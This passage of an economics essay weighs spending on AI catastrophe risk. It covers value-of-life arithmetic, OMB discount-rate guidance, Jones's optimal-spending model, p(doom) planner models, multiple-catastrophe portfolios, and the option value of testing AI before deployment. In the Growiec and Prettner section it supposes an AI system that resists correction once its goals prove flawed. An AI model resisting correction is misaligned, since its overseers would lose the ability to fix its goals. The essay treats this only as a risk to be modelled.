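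Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. The critic answered that governments often fail to reach such agreements even when all would gain. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, as a hopeful example. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that American officials judged it worthwhile to act alone, and even more worthwhile if other countries joined.

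Britain can fund AI work without a treaty, and this work costs much less than the full programme. On the same assumptions, the £120 million for the AI Security Institute would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 550,000.

The same critic objected that a package can pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail. If half of the $400 billion cut the risk by 0.08 percentage points and the other half by 0.02, the first half would be worth $517 billion and the second $129 billion, less than its $200 billion cost. The government should then fund only the first half. Thornley accepted the point but thought that each measure would probably pass on less cautious assumptions, and he added the higher benefit-cost ratios to the chapter. He may well be right about the AI work, because it has to achieve so little to pass. His reply is weaker for the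 wastewater network, which costs twelve times as much.

The critic also complained that officials usually distrust calculations that depend on guesses about risk. Thornley answered that a speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, provided it is unbiased. But the people who estimate how much a programme will achieve often want it funded, and may be too optimistic without realising it.

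Another objection was that cost-benefit analysis bores or repels many voters and politicians. Thornley replied that he and Shulman were proposing a rule for deciding which measures to fund, and that campaigners could use whatever arguments worked best, including longtermist ones, to get those measures adopted.

### From small separate risks to one shared risk

If a roofer falls to his death, his family inherits his savings and other people's lives go on. Shulman and Thornley take values that come mostly from risks of this kind and apply them to an event that kills billions of people together. A standard economic model helps to show how far such values can stretch. Let *u(w)* be how well off a person is while alive with wealth *w*, let *v(w)* be the value to her of leaving that wealth behind when she dies, and let *p* be her chance of dying. Her expected wellbeing is

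(1 − p)u(w) + p·v(w)

To find what she would pay for a very small cut in *p*, economists ask how much wealth she could give up without becoming worse off. The answer, per unit of risk, is her value of a statistical life:

[u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [(1 − p)u′(w) + p·v′(w)]

The numerator is what she loses by dying. The denominator is what an extra dollar is worth to her on average, where *u′* is what it is worth if she lives and *v′* is what it is worth if she dies.

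Suppose a woman has $2 million, including her future earnings, has no use for money after death, and values small reductions in risk at $10 million per statistical life. If her wellbeing is *w* to the power 0.2, where *w* is her wealth, which fits those figures, she would pay about $98,000 to remove a 1% chance of death. Multiplying $10 million by 1% gives $100,000, which is close. But each dollar she spends on safety makes her remaining dollars more valuable to her, so she would not pay 50 times as much to remove a 50% chance of death. She would pay $1.94 million, whereas multiplication gives $5 million, more than she has. Models such as the economist Charles Jones's avoid this problem by working from people's wellbeing directly.

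In the cautious version of Shulman and Thornley's calculation, each American's risk falls by only 0.055 percentage points, at a cost of about $1,200 per person. At that scale, limited incomes make little difference to the average amount people would pay, though $1,200 matters much more to some households than to others. The version with a benefit of $8.05 trillion is more doubtful, because it implies that the average American would pay about $24,000, and a family of four nearly $100,000. Even if that figure is several times too high, the programme's benefits still exceed its cost, as long as it does cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points.

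People may also pay more for safety when they are already in great danger. John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser, who analysed this in 1996, called it the "dead-anyway" effect, because someone who will probably die has less reason to save her money. In the formula, a higher *p* gives more weight to the value of a dollar after death, which is usually lower, so the denominator shrinks and willingness to pay rises. If money is worthless to her after death, her value of a statistical life is 1/(1 − *p*) times what it would be without the danger. This adds only about 1% at the 1% risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate, but 25% at a risk of 20% and 100% at a risk of 50%. The effect therefore matters only to people who think the risk is far higher than Shulman and Thornley do.

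The deaths of other people could matter more. A roofer may take some comfort in knowing that his children will inherit his savings, but a catastrophe might kill them too. In the model, that lowers the value of what he leaves behind, so he would pay more to avoid dying. He would probably also pay to protect his children. Wage studies capture neither effect, since an accident at work rarely endangers a worker's family.

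The cost-benefit test treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 180 million Americans as equal to losing 180,000 for certain. Someone who thinks many deaths at once are worse than the same number of separate deaths would spend more to prevent the disaster. In 1980, however, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that this attitude can conflict with fairness. Suppose two people each face an independent 20% chance of death. The chance that both die is 4%. If one of them instead faced a 40% chance and the other none, the expected number of deaths would be the same, but they could not both die. Someone who prefers the equal risks because they are fairer has to accept a greater chance that both die.

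Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed the research on attitudes to catastrophe in 2017 and found little consistent evidence that people want governments to give extra weight to deaths that happen together. An analyst who increased the benefit to reflect such a preference would therefore be adding her own value judgement. Giving extra weight to especially unpleasant deaths has more official support. The EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than on preventing accidental deaths, and Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics.

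Some critics object to using this approach for disasters. The philosopher John Broome argued that such calculations put a low monetary value on a death only because nobody yet knows whose it will be. Rose-Ackerman, in *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom*, argues that estimates of costs and benefits can inform policy on large, irreversible and uncertain disasters but cannot produce a single correct recommendation. She wants politicians to decide after consulting the public. That is a good reason not to treat the $646 billion figure as decisive, although politicians who ignored it would still have to decide how much to spend on safety.

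### What American guidance says now

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis in two main documents. Circular A-4 covers regulations, and Circular A-94 covers spending programmes. A rule requiring AI companies to test their models would come under A-4, while federal grants for alignment research would come under A-94.

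The 2003 version of A-4 has agencies discount at both 3% and 7%. According to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, the lower rate represents society's preference for having benefits sooner, and the higher rate represents the average pre-tax return on private investment. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB proposed a default rate of 1.7% in April 2023 and adopted 2.0% that November. OMB also dropped the 7% rate. For very distant effects, it set rates that fall gradually to 1.1% by the 2160s, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

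The draft also told agencies to allow for people's dislike of risk and described when they should count effects on other countries. Where an agency could estimate the harm from a catastrophe but not the change in its probability, the draft suggested working out how large a change would justify the cost. The figure of 1 in 65,000 for AI work comes from a calculation of this kind. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, supported a revision with some caveats.

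The new rules lasted little more than a year. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to restore the 2003 version of its guidance on regulations (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). In April OMB's director restored the 1992 version of the circular on spending programmes (Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). Some experts say the law required a peer review before OMB changed its guidance on regulations. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reported that nearly ten months after Trump's order, OMB had not called for a peer review or public comments.

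The 1992 circular sets a standard discount rate of 7% after inflation for public investment. OMB also publishes separate rates each year for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, but analysts may not use them for cost-benefit analysis of public investment (OMB 2026). The rate that Shulman and Thornley chose as a cautious extreme is therefore again the standard one for a federal research programme. One critic of their draft thought 7% far too high, because it includes a reward for taking financial risks as well as for waiting. Their $646 billion benefit would be $945 billion at 3% and $1.04 trillion at 2%, but the result of the test is the same at all three rates.

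The 2003 circular on regulations still lets agencies calculate how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be to justify a rule. It also allows an extra calculation at a lower discount rate when a rule affects future generations. But it tells agencies to focus on benefits to people in the United States and report effects abroad separately, so the main analysis leaves out most of the people an AI safety rule would protect.

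Agencies do not always put a price on lives, even when they have a figure. In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules while it looked for other methods, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency said the old figures had suggested more certainty than the evidence justified. Air pollution kills people every year and researchers have studied it for decades, so an agency that found those estimates too uncertain would have much more difficulty with an estimate for AI.

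## How much spending economic models recommend

Shulman and Thornley checked whether a programme with a fixed budget was worth its cost, whereas the economist Charles Jones tries to work out what the budget should be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that in most of the cases he considers, the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on reducing existential risk from AI. That comes to more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, without counting any benefit to future generations.

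### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person who stands in for everybody. She divides her income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. After *T* years AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and then the danger is over. The chance of extinction is *δ(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. She chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here *u(c)* is her wellbeing from consumption now, *V* is her wellbeing over the rest of her life if she survives, and *β* discounts it because it comes later. Another dollar spent on safety costs her *u′(c)*, the wellbeing she would have had from consuming it. In return she gets a slightly better chance of *V*. She should keep spending until the gain from one more dollar only just covers the loss. If *s* is the share of income she spends on safety, that condition becomes

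s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

The left-hand side is safety spending relative to consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

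As a rough example, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% and that spending 1% more on safety would lower it by 0.01% of its level. Safety spending should then be about 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. He considers these inputs low.

The example is only rough because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises. For a full answer Jones needs a formula for the risk, and he chooses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

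The starting risk is *δ₀*, and *φ* is the share of it that spending could ever remove. *N* is the number of people, each of whom spends *x*, and *α* governs how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the danger arrives after ten years, the starting risk is 1%, and half of that risk is removable. Spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove half of the removable risk. This would cut the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second $31 trillion would cut it to 0.625%.

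Jones's baseline answer is 15.8% of GDP in each of those years. He then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
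| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget can be smaller when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of half, the best share of GDP to spend would fall to 12.5%, because less money would remove most of that risk.

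Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the wait from 5 to 20 years. With no weight on future people, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs where the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

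The 33.1% is the share of Jones's simulations in which optimal spending was zero, not the probability that safety spending is worthless. The figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs and on his assumption that every value within a range was equally likely. Widening the range for the risk cut the number of zero-spending results by more than half, without any new evidence about AI.

### When the best amount is zero

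In Jones's formula the first dollar removes more risk than any later one. If the first dollar isn't worth spending, none is. He gives an approximate condition for this:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

The parameter *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, and *WTP* is what people would pay to remove all of it, measured in years of GDP. To estimate *WTP*, Jones takes a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. In ten years she will have three-quarters of that time left, so after discounting, her remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying this by the removable risk of 0.5% gives a *WTP* of 0.6 years of GDP.

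The baseline value of the left-hand side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if spending a year's GDP were a fifth as effective, the value would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1%. The zeros in the simulations come mostly from runs in which the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

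The *T* in this condition is hard to justify. Spending a year's GDP would halve a risk that people would pay 0.6 years of GDP to eliminate, so it buys safety worth 0.3 years of GDP, less than it costs. The condition gives 3 instead of 0.3 because *T* multiplies the result by ten. Jones appears to count the effect of ten years of safety spending but only one year of lost consumption. If the consumption of a full decade were counted, a life worth 180 years of consumption would be worth only 18 times that amount, which would cancel the factor of ten.

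The headline result also recommends spending more than the reduction in risk is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person at Jones's figure of $85,000 a year. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 a person if a life is worth $10 million. If the same percentage is applied to consumption instead of GDP, the cost is still $88,000 a person. Jones values removing the entire 1% risk at $100,000 a person, which is less than the $134,000 spent to remove a third of it.

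Counting the spending for all ten years sharply lowers the recommendations. The rough example falls from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18% a year, or $56 billion. The baseline budget falls to zero unless the starting risk is above about 2.4% or a life is worth more than about $24 million. At a risk of 5%, the model recommends 8.3% of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so 5% is a defensible assumption. He also points out that AI could make future lives longer and richer, and so worth more than $10 million.

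Very large budgets are therefore justified only if the risk, the value of life or the effectiveness of spending is higher than the baseline assumes. Jones's published figures have not changed. The abstract of Jones's chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* repeats the headline numbers of the March 2025 draft. The only notable change is that it places the danger within "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. In January 2026 Gilson still reported an average of slightly more than 8% and a zero in about a third of the runs.

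### What a dollar buys, and who spends it

Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes, so Jones assumes a baseline figure, and his answers depend heavily on it. In slides from August 2025, he calls it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, a year. Over ten years that would cost each American about $3,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would have to cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. Under his baseline, it would cut the risk by only 0.011 points. It would be worthwhile if safety work were three times as effective as he assumes, which no evidence rules out.

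The smooth curve relating spending to risk reduction is also an assumption. Research may achieve nothing for years and then suddenly solve a problem, or a few cheap precautions may remove most of the danger before the expensive work begins. In the second case, a budget far below 1% of GDP could be very good value, and the next $100 billion could achieve almost nothing.

Jones's model also rules out free riding, because when the typical person spends *x*, so do all *N* people. The model therefore describes what a government could do with a tax, and is little help in predicting what individuals would give voluntarily. Because a single typical person represents everyone, the model leaves out disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

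Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed the paper at a conference of American economists. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he called the paper "admirably bold" and its analysis transparent. He noted huge uncertainty about its inputs but didn't think a lack of data was a reason to abandon the question. Later work has begun to treat the effectiveness of safety work as a separate unknown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which is about dividing computing power instead of money, cites Jones alongside a model of how fast to develop AI when the productivity of safety research is uncertain.

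### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones begins by comparing AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic. Faced with a disease that had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

He admits the comparison is limited. The pandemic was fairly short, while people in his model pay for a decade, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming it would kill 0.44% of people.

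The 0.3% also shouldn't be compared with the 4%, because it is the share of people who died despite the country's precautions. The benefit of the precautions was the deaths they prevented. A loss of 4% of GDP is about $3,400 a person. At $10 million a life, the precautions were worth that loss if they saved 0.034% of the population, or about 112,000 Americans. To know whether they did, we would need to estimate how well lockdowns and caution worked, which we can't do from the death rate alone.

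People also had a selfish reason to stay at home in 2020, because it lowered their own chance of catching the virus whatever their neighbours did. Someone who pays for alignment research gets almost none of the benefit herself. So although the pandemic is good evidence that people will give up a lot of income to avoid death, it is weaker evidence that they will pay into a common fund to avoid it.

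### What a planner would pay

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept on humanity's behalf in exchange for faster economic growth, and how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk. Unlike Jones, they allow for danger that comes late, for instance from an AI system that starts out with good goals but resists correction when those goals turn out to be flawed.

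Their answers depend mainly on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. They write wellbeing as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to live, and *θ* is the curvature. When *θ* is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of wellbeing, and life can go on getting better without limit. When *θ* is 2, wellbeing is 1 − 1/*C*, which never reaches 1. A person with ten times the minimum is at 0.9, and doubling her consumption brings her to 0.95. Unlimited wealth would add only another 0.05. With higher curvature, people have less to gain from growth and more reason to protect the life they already have.

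Suppose advanced AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3%. The greatest risk of immediate extinction she would accept is then:

| Curvature (θ) | Greatest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most of the evidence on how individuals behave. With these values, the planner would refuse advanced AI unless it was almost completely safe. They warn that the same number also determines how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and that nobody knows whether it accurately reflects their attitude to extinction.

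The smallest figure in the table depends on the minimum consumption a person needs to live. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put it at about a dollar a year. When *θ* is 2, wellbeing is then within 0.002% of its maximum, so even unlimited growth is worth almost no risk. With a minimum of $500 a year, the same calculation gives an acceptable risk of about 0.6%, some 500 times higher.

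The extinction risk people would accept also depends on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones reports from an earlier paper of his that a society with logarithmic utility would accept a one-time 33% risk of extinction for growth of 10% a year, but only 2% or less if the curvature of utility is 2 or 3. If AI also halved death rates, people would accept a risk of about 25% even at a curvature of 3, because they would be exchanging one risk of death for another. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could also raise other risks, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

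Growiec and Prettner report willingness to pay only for logarithmic utility. With higher curvature, they say, the planner would either refuse the technology or give up nearly everything to make it safe. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, she would give up about 70% or more of consumption in every future year. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, she would give up 87.5%. Adding a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later from a system that resists correction raises this to 93.9%. If both risks were 1%, she would still give up more than 10%.

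These percentages are less drastic than they sound because the planner's economy is growing explosively. At 30% a year, consumption grows eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it sets people back about seven years. The first few years would be miserable, but within a decade people would be richer than they are today. At 2% growth, the same sacrifice would set them back more than a century.

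The percentages are also a maximum price for complete safety, and Growiec and Prettner don't estimate how much safer a given amount of spending would make AI. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", and cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is more than three times that. Spending is still a tiny fraction of any of their figures, but that is underinvestment only if more money would make AI safer.

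### Several catastrophes at once

A government that accepted either model's largest figures for AI would still need to fund programmes against pandemics and nuclear war. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that when programmes are large, it can be a mistake to fund every one that passes the cost-benefit test.

In their example, two disasters are certain to happen at a future date unless somebody prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. People with a curvature of 2 would pay 40% to prevent one disaster while the other still loomed, so each project passes. Consumption would then be as follows, with today's level set at 1:

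| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Total wellbeing here is minus the sum of 1 ÷ consumption in each of the two periods, so values closer to zero are better. Preventing only one disaster is best, followed by preventing both, then preventing neither. Paying for the first project leaves people much poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. The second project is then worth only 33% of what they have left, but it costs 35%.

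The second disaster also raises the value of the first project. People would pay 33% to prevent the first disaster if it were the only threat, but 40% if both threatened. They would pay more because the second disaster would leave them poor, and poor people have a greater need for whatever they can save.

Starting with the worst disaster and working down the list may not identify the best set of disasters to prevent. In Martin and Pindyck's example of three disasters, preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, so a government that could afford only one project should choose that one. Yet the best overall plan is to prevent the second and third disasters and live with the first.

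The ordinary test still works for a £120 million institute or a $10 billion research programme, because neither is large enough to make a country noticeably poorer. It would fail only if there were so many such programmes that together they took a large share of income. But if a government calculates a budget like 15.8% of GDP for AI risk, and similar ones for pandemics and nuclear war, each as if the others didn't exist, it can't just add them up.

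The disasters in that paper destroy wealth but kill nobody. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, account for deaths by treating each one as a very large loss of consumption. They set the value of a statistical life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption. If utility has a curvature of 2, dying is as bad as losing 87.5% of one's consumption, and a disaster that kills 5% of people at random is as bad as one that cuts everybody's consumption by 26%.

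Preventing deadly disasters is therefore worth much more, and paying to prevent one can reduce how much people would pay for other projects. Pindyck and Martin compare a pandemic that has a 2% chance of striking each year and kills 5% of people on average with nuclear terrorism, which has a 4% chance and cuts consumption by about 5.5%. With a curvature of 2, people would give up 26.5% of consumption to prevent the pandemic and 15.3% to prevent the terrorism, but only 35.7% to prevent both.

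But if each project costs 5% of consumption, it is best to do both. Changing the inputs sometimes makes it best to do only one, but each time the rejected project was worth less than its 5% cost and would have failed the ordinary test anyway. Martin and Pindyck's surprising result arises only when projects are large and their costs are close to their benefits. A cheap programme that removes a lot of risk is worth funding even if the government already pays for several others.

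The value of preventing one deadly disaster also depends on the risk of others, because someone saved from a pandemic gains little if AI kills her the following year. Making AI safer therefore makes pandemic protection more valuable, and vice versa. A 1% risk from AI lowers the value of pandemic protection by only about 1%, but the 50% risk that some researchers expect would lower it by roughly half.

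## Option value: paying to keep a choice open

Supporters of AI safety spending sometimes say that it keeps humanity's options open. A system that has spread through the economy may be impossible to withdraw, and nobody can reverse an extinction. Economists have used the term "option value" for two theories of what an open option is worth. One is about paying now for something you may or may not want later, and the other is about delaying an irreversible decision until you know more.

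### Paying for a visit that may never happen

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that some services sold to individuals also benefit people who never buy them. If the private owner of a park with unique giant trees charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay and still loses money, he will close it. Yet many people who have never been might want to go one day, and would pay something now to be sure they could. The owner can't collect that money, because each of these people can wait for others to pay to keep the park open. Weisbrod thought a subsidy could be justified if visitors and possible visitors together would pay enough to cover the costs.

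Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, reviewed the long argument that followed. They argued that option value is significant only if people are unsure whether they will want the good, can't store it, have no close substitute, and would find it very costly to restart supply. (Someone certain she will never visit the park may still be glad it exists, but that is a separate kind of value.) Human survival easily meets the last three conditions. It fits the first badly, because the uncertainty is about whether people will survive, and few doubt that they will want to.

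Economists measure the value of keeping something available by comparing two amounts. The option price is the most a person would pay in advance to keep it available, whatever happens later. The expected surplus is the average of what she would pay in each possible future if she knew that future was coming, weighted by probability. Option value is the option price minus the expected surplus.

Option value can be positive or negative. Suppose a woman has £100, and each doubling of her money adds the same amount to her wellbeing. She has a 50% chance of falling ill, and without a local clinic, illness would be as bad as losing £50. If she knew she would fall ill, she would pay £50 for the clinic, so her expected surplus is £25. But she would pay up to £29.29 in advance, because the clinic removes a gamble she dislikes. Suppose instead that she has a 50% chance of being free to visit a park,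 and a visit would be as good as an extra £50. Her expected surplus is again £25, but she would pay only £21.92 in advance, because she might pay and then never go. Subtracting the expected surplus from the most she would pay in advance gives an option value of £4.29 for the clinic and −£3.08 for the park.

In 1971 Cicchetti and Freeman claimed to have proved that option value is positive for anyone who dislikes risk. In 1972 Richard Schmalensee showed that whether it is positive or negative depends on a person's preferences and circumstances. Reiling and Anderson found that the 1971 proof depended on treating two different outcomes as equally good for the buyer. They add that whatever replaces the park may have an option value too. Likewise, someone who may one day need a medicine that only advanced AI could discover would pay to keep that possibility open.

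Even when option value is positive, an analyst shouldn't add it to a benefit already measured by option price. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis under Uncertainty*, a 1984 reply to critics of his 1981 paper, Graham says that option price exactly equals a project's benefit when its cost is certain, the people affected are similar and they all face the same risk together. An AI catastrophe is a shared risk, but the people facing it differ greatly in wealth and in how likely they think it is.

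The value of a statistical life already measures what people would pay in advance. The woman with $2 million in the earlier example would pay about $98,000 to remove a 1% chance of death. If she knew that she would die without the protection, she could pay at most her $2 million, so her expected surplus is 1% of that, or $20,000. The $98,000 therefore already includes $78,000 of option value. Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion is also based on what people would pay in advance, so adding an option value for the same lives would count part of the benefit twice.

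According to the textbook chapter *Option Price and Option Value* (2017), economists now generally regard option price as the correct measure under uncertainty, but analysts almost always calculate expected surplus because it is easier. Schmalensee recommended expected surplus as the best available approximation. The error may be small for a park, but expected surplus can understate the benefit of protection against death nearly fivefold, as the example shows.

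Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that governments can ignore people's dislike of risk when evaluating public projects, because the cost of bearing a risk almost disappears when a very large number of people share it. If a dam loses $330 million, each American loses a dollar. But people can't spread the loss from a deadly catastrophe this way, because each victim loses her whole life however many others die.

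### Waiting to learn

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the other idea, now called quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry introduced it the same year. The OECD defines it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Waiting can have this value even if nobody dislikes risk, but only if people will learn something in the meantime.

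Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain it with a decision about whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development brings a known benefit *B* today. Later it will turn out to bring either a further gain or a loss of size *L*, and the probability of the loss is *q*. An owner who waits until he knows can develop the land only if the news is good. He gives up *B* but avoids an expected loss of *qL*. He should therefore develop at once if

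B > qL

and wait if *B* is smaller. An owner who replaces the uncertain future with its average overlooks *qL* and is too quick to build. But waiting isn't always right, since *B* may be large enough to justify building today.

The same reasoning gives a value for testing an AI system. Suppose deploying a system yields 100 with probability 0.9 and −1,000 with probability 0.1, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Deploying now is worth 90 − 100 = −10 on average, so it is better not to deploy at all, which is worth 0. Waiting a year would reduce the gain to 90. The choices are then:

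- With a perfect test, the developer deploys only if the system is safe. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81.
- With a test that catches half the dangerous cases and never rejects a safe system, there is a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous one. Waiting is worth 81 − 50 = 31.
- With no test, deploying a year later is worth 81 − 100 = −19. The best choice is never to deploy, which is worth 0.

Society should therefore be willing to spend up to 81 on the perfect test and 31 on the weaker one, so perfecting the weaker test is worth another 50. A test that catches less than 19% of dangerous cases is worth nothing here, because it would be better not to deploy the system even if it passed. Money spent improving a test from 0% to 19% is wasted unless someone improves it further. Jones assumes the opposite pattern, in which returns diminish as spending rises.

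The value of a test also depends on how dangerous people thought the system was beforehand.

| Chance of harm | Deploy now | Wait, then deploy untested | Wait for a perfect test | What the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | −19 | 81 | 81 |
| 5% | 45 | 35.5 | 85.5 | 40.5 |
| 0.5% | 94.5 | 84.6 | 89.6 | 0 |

At a 5% chance of harm, the test raises the value of waiting by 50, which is the quasi-option value. But the developer could have had 45 by deploying immediately, so the test is worth only 40.5. A funder therefore can't simply use quasi-option value as a budget. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) confirmed that quasi-option value is related to the value of information but distinct from it. At a 0.5% chance of harm, the quasi-option value is still 5, but waiting costs 10, so deploying immediately is better. With these payoffs, a perfect test is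 worth waiting for only if the chance of harm is above about 1%.

A developer may not pay for the test even when society should. Suppose the developer would bear only 200 of the 1,000 in damage, perhaps because it would go bankrupt first. Deploying now is worth 90 − 20 = 70 to the developer, and waiting for a perfect test is worth 81, so the developer would pay up to 11 for a test worth 81 to society. It would pay at most 1 for the weaker test, so if that test cost 2, it would deploy at once.

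*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) recommends a policy with a similar structure. The regulator decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must first experiment with it in a restricted setting. If an experiment is required, the regulator uses the results to decide between public release and withdrawal. The paper finds that a tax on expected harm can't achieve the same outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

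### Adopting a technology that may be hard to give up

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea of waiting to learn to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. The economists' example is schools, which may be unable to stop using chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

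A planner who cares about everyone should let a sector switch when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck

The loss includes both the continuing damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. In the numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, arrives after 20 years on average. When it struck, half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. People become more optimistic with each year that passes without a disaster. The chance that one is still to come falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40.

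In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt a new technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the least dangerous sectors. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. They give two reasons why faster growth slows adoption. They assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it. Fast growth also makes a short delay less harmful, because most of the benefit lies far in the future. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

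Private firms in this model adopt AI too quickly because others bear part of the damage. They may also adopt the most dangerous uses first. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for social media companies while doing great harm to democracy. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but can't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a rule that lets safer sectors adopt freely and makes the others wait.

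The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative and depend heavily on how fast people learn. If a coming disaster took an average of 5 years to arrive instead of 20, the model's formula would give full adoption after about 21 years in the slower-growth case and 25 in the faster one. In the model, people learn that the technology is dangerous only when the disaster happens. Learning this from a laboratory test first would be much more valuable, because it would also prevent the damage, so there seems to be a strong argument for funding research that uncovers dangers early.

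In the model, learning also doesn't depend on use. Under its formula, no sector adopts the slower-growing technology for about the first 18 years, partly because that technology starts out no more productive than the old one, yet people become steadily more confident in it during that time. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that early use might teach people more, or increase the risk.

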